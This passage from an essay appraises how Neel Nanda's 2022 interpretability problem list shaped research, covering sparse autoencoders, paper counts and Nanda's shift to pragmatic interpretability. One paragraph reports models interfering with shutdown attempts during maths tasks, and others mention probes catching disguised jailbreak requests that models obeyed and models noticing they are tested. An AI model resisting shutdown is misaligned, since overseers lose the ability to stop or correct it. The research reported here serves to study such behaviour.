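Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted early results from the method in mid-December 2022, about two weeks before Nanda's first post. They made artificial data out of known features and found that a simple autoencoder with an L1 penalty could recover those features. Nanda thanked Sharkey, among others, for feedback on the list's introduction, so he may well have known about the result. At the time, the experiment was promising but used only artificial data, and Nanda was choosing problems on which a beginner could make quick progress.

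The wider turn to autoencoders began in the autumn of 2023. In September, Sharkey and others reported that autoencoders trained on small language models found features that were easier to interpret than single neurons. In October, researchers at Anthropic split 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 features, many with a clear meaning. In May 2024, Anthropic reported similar results for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, which addressed the worry that the method would work only on very small models.

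The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a catalogue of the year's research, sorts interpretability papers under 14 headings on its page *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*. The headings add up to 202 papers. The table compares four of these headings with the 2022 list.

| Heading in the review | Papers | Share | Nearest categories in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding | 44 | 22% | None, though superposition is the difficulty it addresses |
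| Reverse engineering | 33 | 16% | Toy language models, circuits, algorithmic problems |
| Learning dynamics | 14 | 7% | Training dynamics |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 3 | 1% | None |
| Ten other headings | 108 | 53% | Various |

Sparse coding, which covers sparse autoencoders and related methods, was the largest heading. The counts cover a single year, with no matching count for 2022 or 2023, so they show the area's size after the turn but not its growth. The review's compilers also admit that their division of the subject "isn't very conceptually clean".

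The turn to sparse autoencoders shows that the list didn't keep the field as a whole working on its problems. Experienced teams began that turn, and Nanda had not written the list for them. Newcomers who used the tracker seem to have been less affected. In the first 98 rows of the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, six of the 16 dated claims come from the roughly nine months before October 2023 and ten from the roughly 20 months afterwards, so the rate fell only from about 0.65 a month to 0.5. These numbers are tiny, and they leave out newcomers who worked on sparse autoencoders instead, because the tracker has no row for that. Still, they suggest that some people went on choosing from the list while researchers elsewhere were moving on.

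The list left out sparse autoencoders, but it has 45 entries on superposition, and researchers adopted sparse autoencoders because they hoped to undo superposition. The early entries in Kunvar's *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* ask readers to vary a published toy model, build new ones, or find out how an induction head uses 64 dimensions to store which of 50,000 tokens to copy. Someone who had done a few of these would have understood why sparse autoencoders mattered. It is unknown whether many people went from these problems to the new method, because hardly anyone with recorded work in the category has had their later projects traced.

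Later lists followed the shift to sparse autoencoders. Apollo published its ideas about nine months after the Anthropic paper of October 2023, and half of them concerned sparse dictionary learning, so the list can't have caused the shift. It may have drawn more people into the area, but a newcomer in July 2024 would have come across sparse autoencoders almost anywhere.

Moves away from a topic can also show whether researchers were steered. Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind publicly turned away from sparse autoencoders in early 2025, yet sparse coding was still the largest heading that year, with 44 papers. Papers often take six months or more to write and publish, so many of these must have been started before the team's announcement, and a similar count for 2026 would be a fairer test. Still, one influential team's change of mind evidently did not make everyone else leave the area within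 months.

### The complaint about simple tasks

In his 2023 post, Chan also criticised the kind of work that the list encouraged. He thought that interpretability researchers still concentrated on simple algorithmic tasks and so missed most of the interesting behaviour of neural networks. He also thought they were putting too much effort into explaining larger models and too little into harder tasks or more complete explanations.

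Chan used the indirect object circuit as an example of an incomplete explanation. When researchers tested the explanation by causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations that the explanation treats as equivalent, it recovered only about half of the model's performance. Chan argued that understanding whole networks would require much better explanations. The criticism is fair, and Chan had himself co-written the best-known study of an algorithmic task.

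The usual reply is that the problems were for training. The commenter on the MATS letter argued that people in traditional sciences often spend years on toy problems that no serious researcher would work on, because that is how they learn to think and to use the tools. On this view, a project on sorting lists, like a chemistry student's first titration, shouldn't be judged by whether it advances the field.

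Nanda's introduction to the list supports the reply only in part. It supports the reply on the algorithmic problems, which he called easier and less useful and recommended for practising skills and testing techniques. He also wrote that a project that failed but taught its author something was still "a big win", and that such skills were a foundation for more ambitious work.

In the introduction, Nanda also presented the list as more than practice. He wrote that the field's open questions "might have really impactful results", that his problems ranged from toy exercises to serious research projects, and that he hoped readers would learn where they could add value. He didn't offer the categories on real language models, reinforcement learning or techniques as exercises, so it is reasonable to ask whether the answers to those problems were worth having.

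So the reply works for the problems that people mostly finished and is weaker for the rest of the list. That is awkward for the list as a research agenda, since more than half of the recorded work in the first 98 rows was in the category Nanda had called less useful. Beginners aren't to blame for this, because they followed Nanda's advice to choose problems on which they could make progress.

The defence that toy problems trained people also depends on what those people did next. Clement Neo went from a weekend project on one neuron in GPT-2 Large to research on addition with Quirke and Barez, and the group that began with a crude report on number sequences went on to study circuits in Llama-2-7B. Neither became a specialist in toy tasks, though addition in small networks is still an algorithmic problem. But these people published papers, and the defence is mainly about people who didn't.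 It holds if most of them moved on to harder questions, whereas Chan's criticism applies if most stopped after the first project or stayed with small networks because the methods were familiar.

### How Nanda's aims changed

When Nanda withdrew his recommendation of the list in July 2024, he had changed his mind about which topics to work on, but his view of the field's purpose was the same. His talk *Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2024), dated the next day, begins with the hypothesis that models learn algorithms people can understand. He described the job as reverse-engineering those algorithms rigorously without fooling oneself. The 2022 problems on circuits and small networks fit that description.

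Nanda's aims for interpretability had also changed by July 2025, when he described moving from "idealistic ambition to optimistic pragmatism" in an interview recorded with 80,000 Hours. He had entered the field impressed by Chris Olah's work on image models, which found neurons that detect curves, and by the unexpectedly neat method that his own small network had learned for modular addition. It seemed possible to him then to understand everything important in a model. He now thinks that this was worth trying but hasn't worked very well, because real networks are too messy. He and the host agreed that if researchers understand 90% of a network, the deception they are worried about could be in the other 10%. Nanda once saw a low chance of interpretability being enormously important, and he now expects a high chance of it being moderately important.

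Experiments by Nanda's team contributed to this change. They compared sparse autoencoders with probes at detecting harmful requests that users had disguised to get past a model's refusals. The tools had to work on kinds of disguise that were not in their training data. Even when the model went along with a request, its activations showed that it had recognised the request as harmful, and a simple probe could detect this with little compute. Nanda warned against making too much of the success rate, since nobody had yet tried hard to fool the probes. The result still counted against sparse autoencoders, the more elaborate method, on which the field had spent far more effort.

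Another example from the interviews did not involve examining activations. Some models had interfered with attempts to shut them down while they worked through a set of maths problems, and observers feared this was self-preservation. One of Nanda's colleagues read the model's written reasoning and found that it was trying to finish its task. When the team added to the prompt that allowing the shutdown mattered more than the maths, the interference stopped completely. Nanda told Wiblin, the interviewer, that anyone could do this kind of research on an open model outside a large laboratory. For a beginner, this work is about as accessible as problem 2.19, and it needs none of the tools that the 2022 list supplied.

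In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) announced that Nanda's team had shifted over the previous year from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe. Under this approach, researchers should measure each project's progress on a proxy task, which is a task on today's models that stands in for the real goal. They should start with the simplest methods, such as prompting or probing, and design new ones only when those fail. In a talk on the same change, Nanda gave the example of Anthropic's work on models that realise they are being tested, where simply adding a vector to the activations had done better than complex methods.

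Most of the 2022 problems would fail these standards. For example, the logit difference is a good measure of whether early heads in the indirect object circuit have backups, but it isn't a proxy for anything outside the circuit. Most of the algorithmic problems have the same defect. This doesn't mean Nanda chose badly in 2022, when he had little evidence that the ambitious programme would fall short. People working on problems like his supplied some of that evidence. He still advises beginners to learn activation patching, which the old problems taught well.

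A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* criticized the new standards, arguing that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important scientific breakthroughs will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. If that is right, a list of questions about small networks driven by curiosity may have more value than a list of useful tasks. Another commenter was reluctant to encourage curiosity for its own sake, since it had also driven much of the AI progress that worries safety researchers. Nanda's team leaves some room for curiosity in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, advising researchers on exploratory projects to choose a setting that is likely to be useful, limit the time and then test the findings on a proxy task.

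The post is also another attempt to steer research, because the team calls on other researchers to join it. It is too early to measure the response. The 2025 review lists three papers under "pragmatic interpretability", and one of them is the post. The review estimates that 30 to 60 full-time-equivalent researchers work in the area, but the people it names there include the philosopher David Chalmers and the head of Anthropic, so it must define the area loosely.

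Nanda also thinks mechanistic interpretability is now probably too popular compared with other research on AI alignment. In 2023, Chan wanted other areas to have lists like Nanda's so that they could attract people too. If Chan was right about why the field grew, Nanda's success in recruiting newcomers helped create the imbalance he now describes.

### Data that would separate the explanations

The simplest useful evidence would be the topics of newcomers' projects before and after a list appeared. Apart Research's hackathons come close to providing this. Entrants submitted 25 projects in November 2022, before the list, and 15 in January 2023, when the event page pointed to it. Someone could sort all 40 by topic, without knowing which event each came from, and then count how many from each event match an entry on the list.

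A small difference would be weak evidence that the list steered projects. If 5 of the 25 November projects and 6 of the 15 January projects matched the list, the share would have doubled from 20% to 40%. But that 20-point difference would have a standard error of about 15 points, so chance could easily explain it. Pooling later events would reduce this error.

The comparison also needs a control group, since topics drift for other reasons. One would want events whose organisers didn't mention the list, and could then calculate

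effect = (*a*₁ − *a*₀) − (*b*₁ − *b*₀)

Here *a* is the share of projects matching the list at events that pointed to it, *b* is the share at events that did not, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the list appeared. If *a* rose from 20% to 45% and *b* from 20% to 35%, the list would account for 10 points of the rise in *a*, and growing general interest in such topics would account for the other 15. The estimate would be too low if people at the second group of events had found the list on their own.

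Testing whether lists draw people into the field is harder. MATS could compare how many people applied to interpretability mentors and to other mentors in each round since 2022. This would partly account for the general rise in interest in language models after OpenAI released ChatGPT, four weeks before Nanda's first post. It would not separate the effect of the list from that of Nanda's tutorials and software, which appeared over much the same period.

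Organisers could also ask teams on the submission form where their idea came from and what they would have done otherwise. The answers would have settled many of the doubtful cases in the tracker. An experiment would be better, because people are not always good judges of what influenced them. A hackathon could give every team the same software and tutorials but show a problem list to only half of them, chosen at random. Organisers would learn whether the list changed the teams' topics, whether teams that had it finished more often, and what beginners choose without one.
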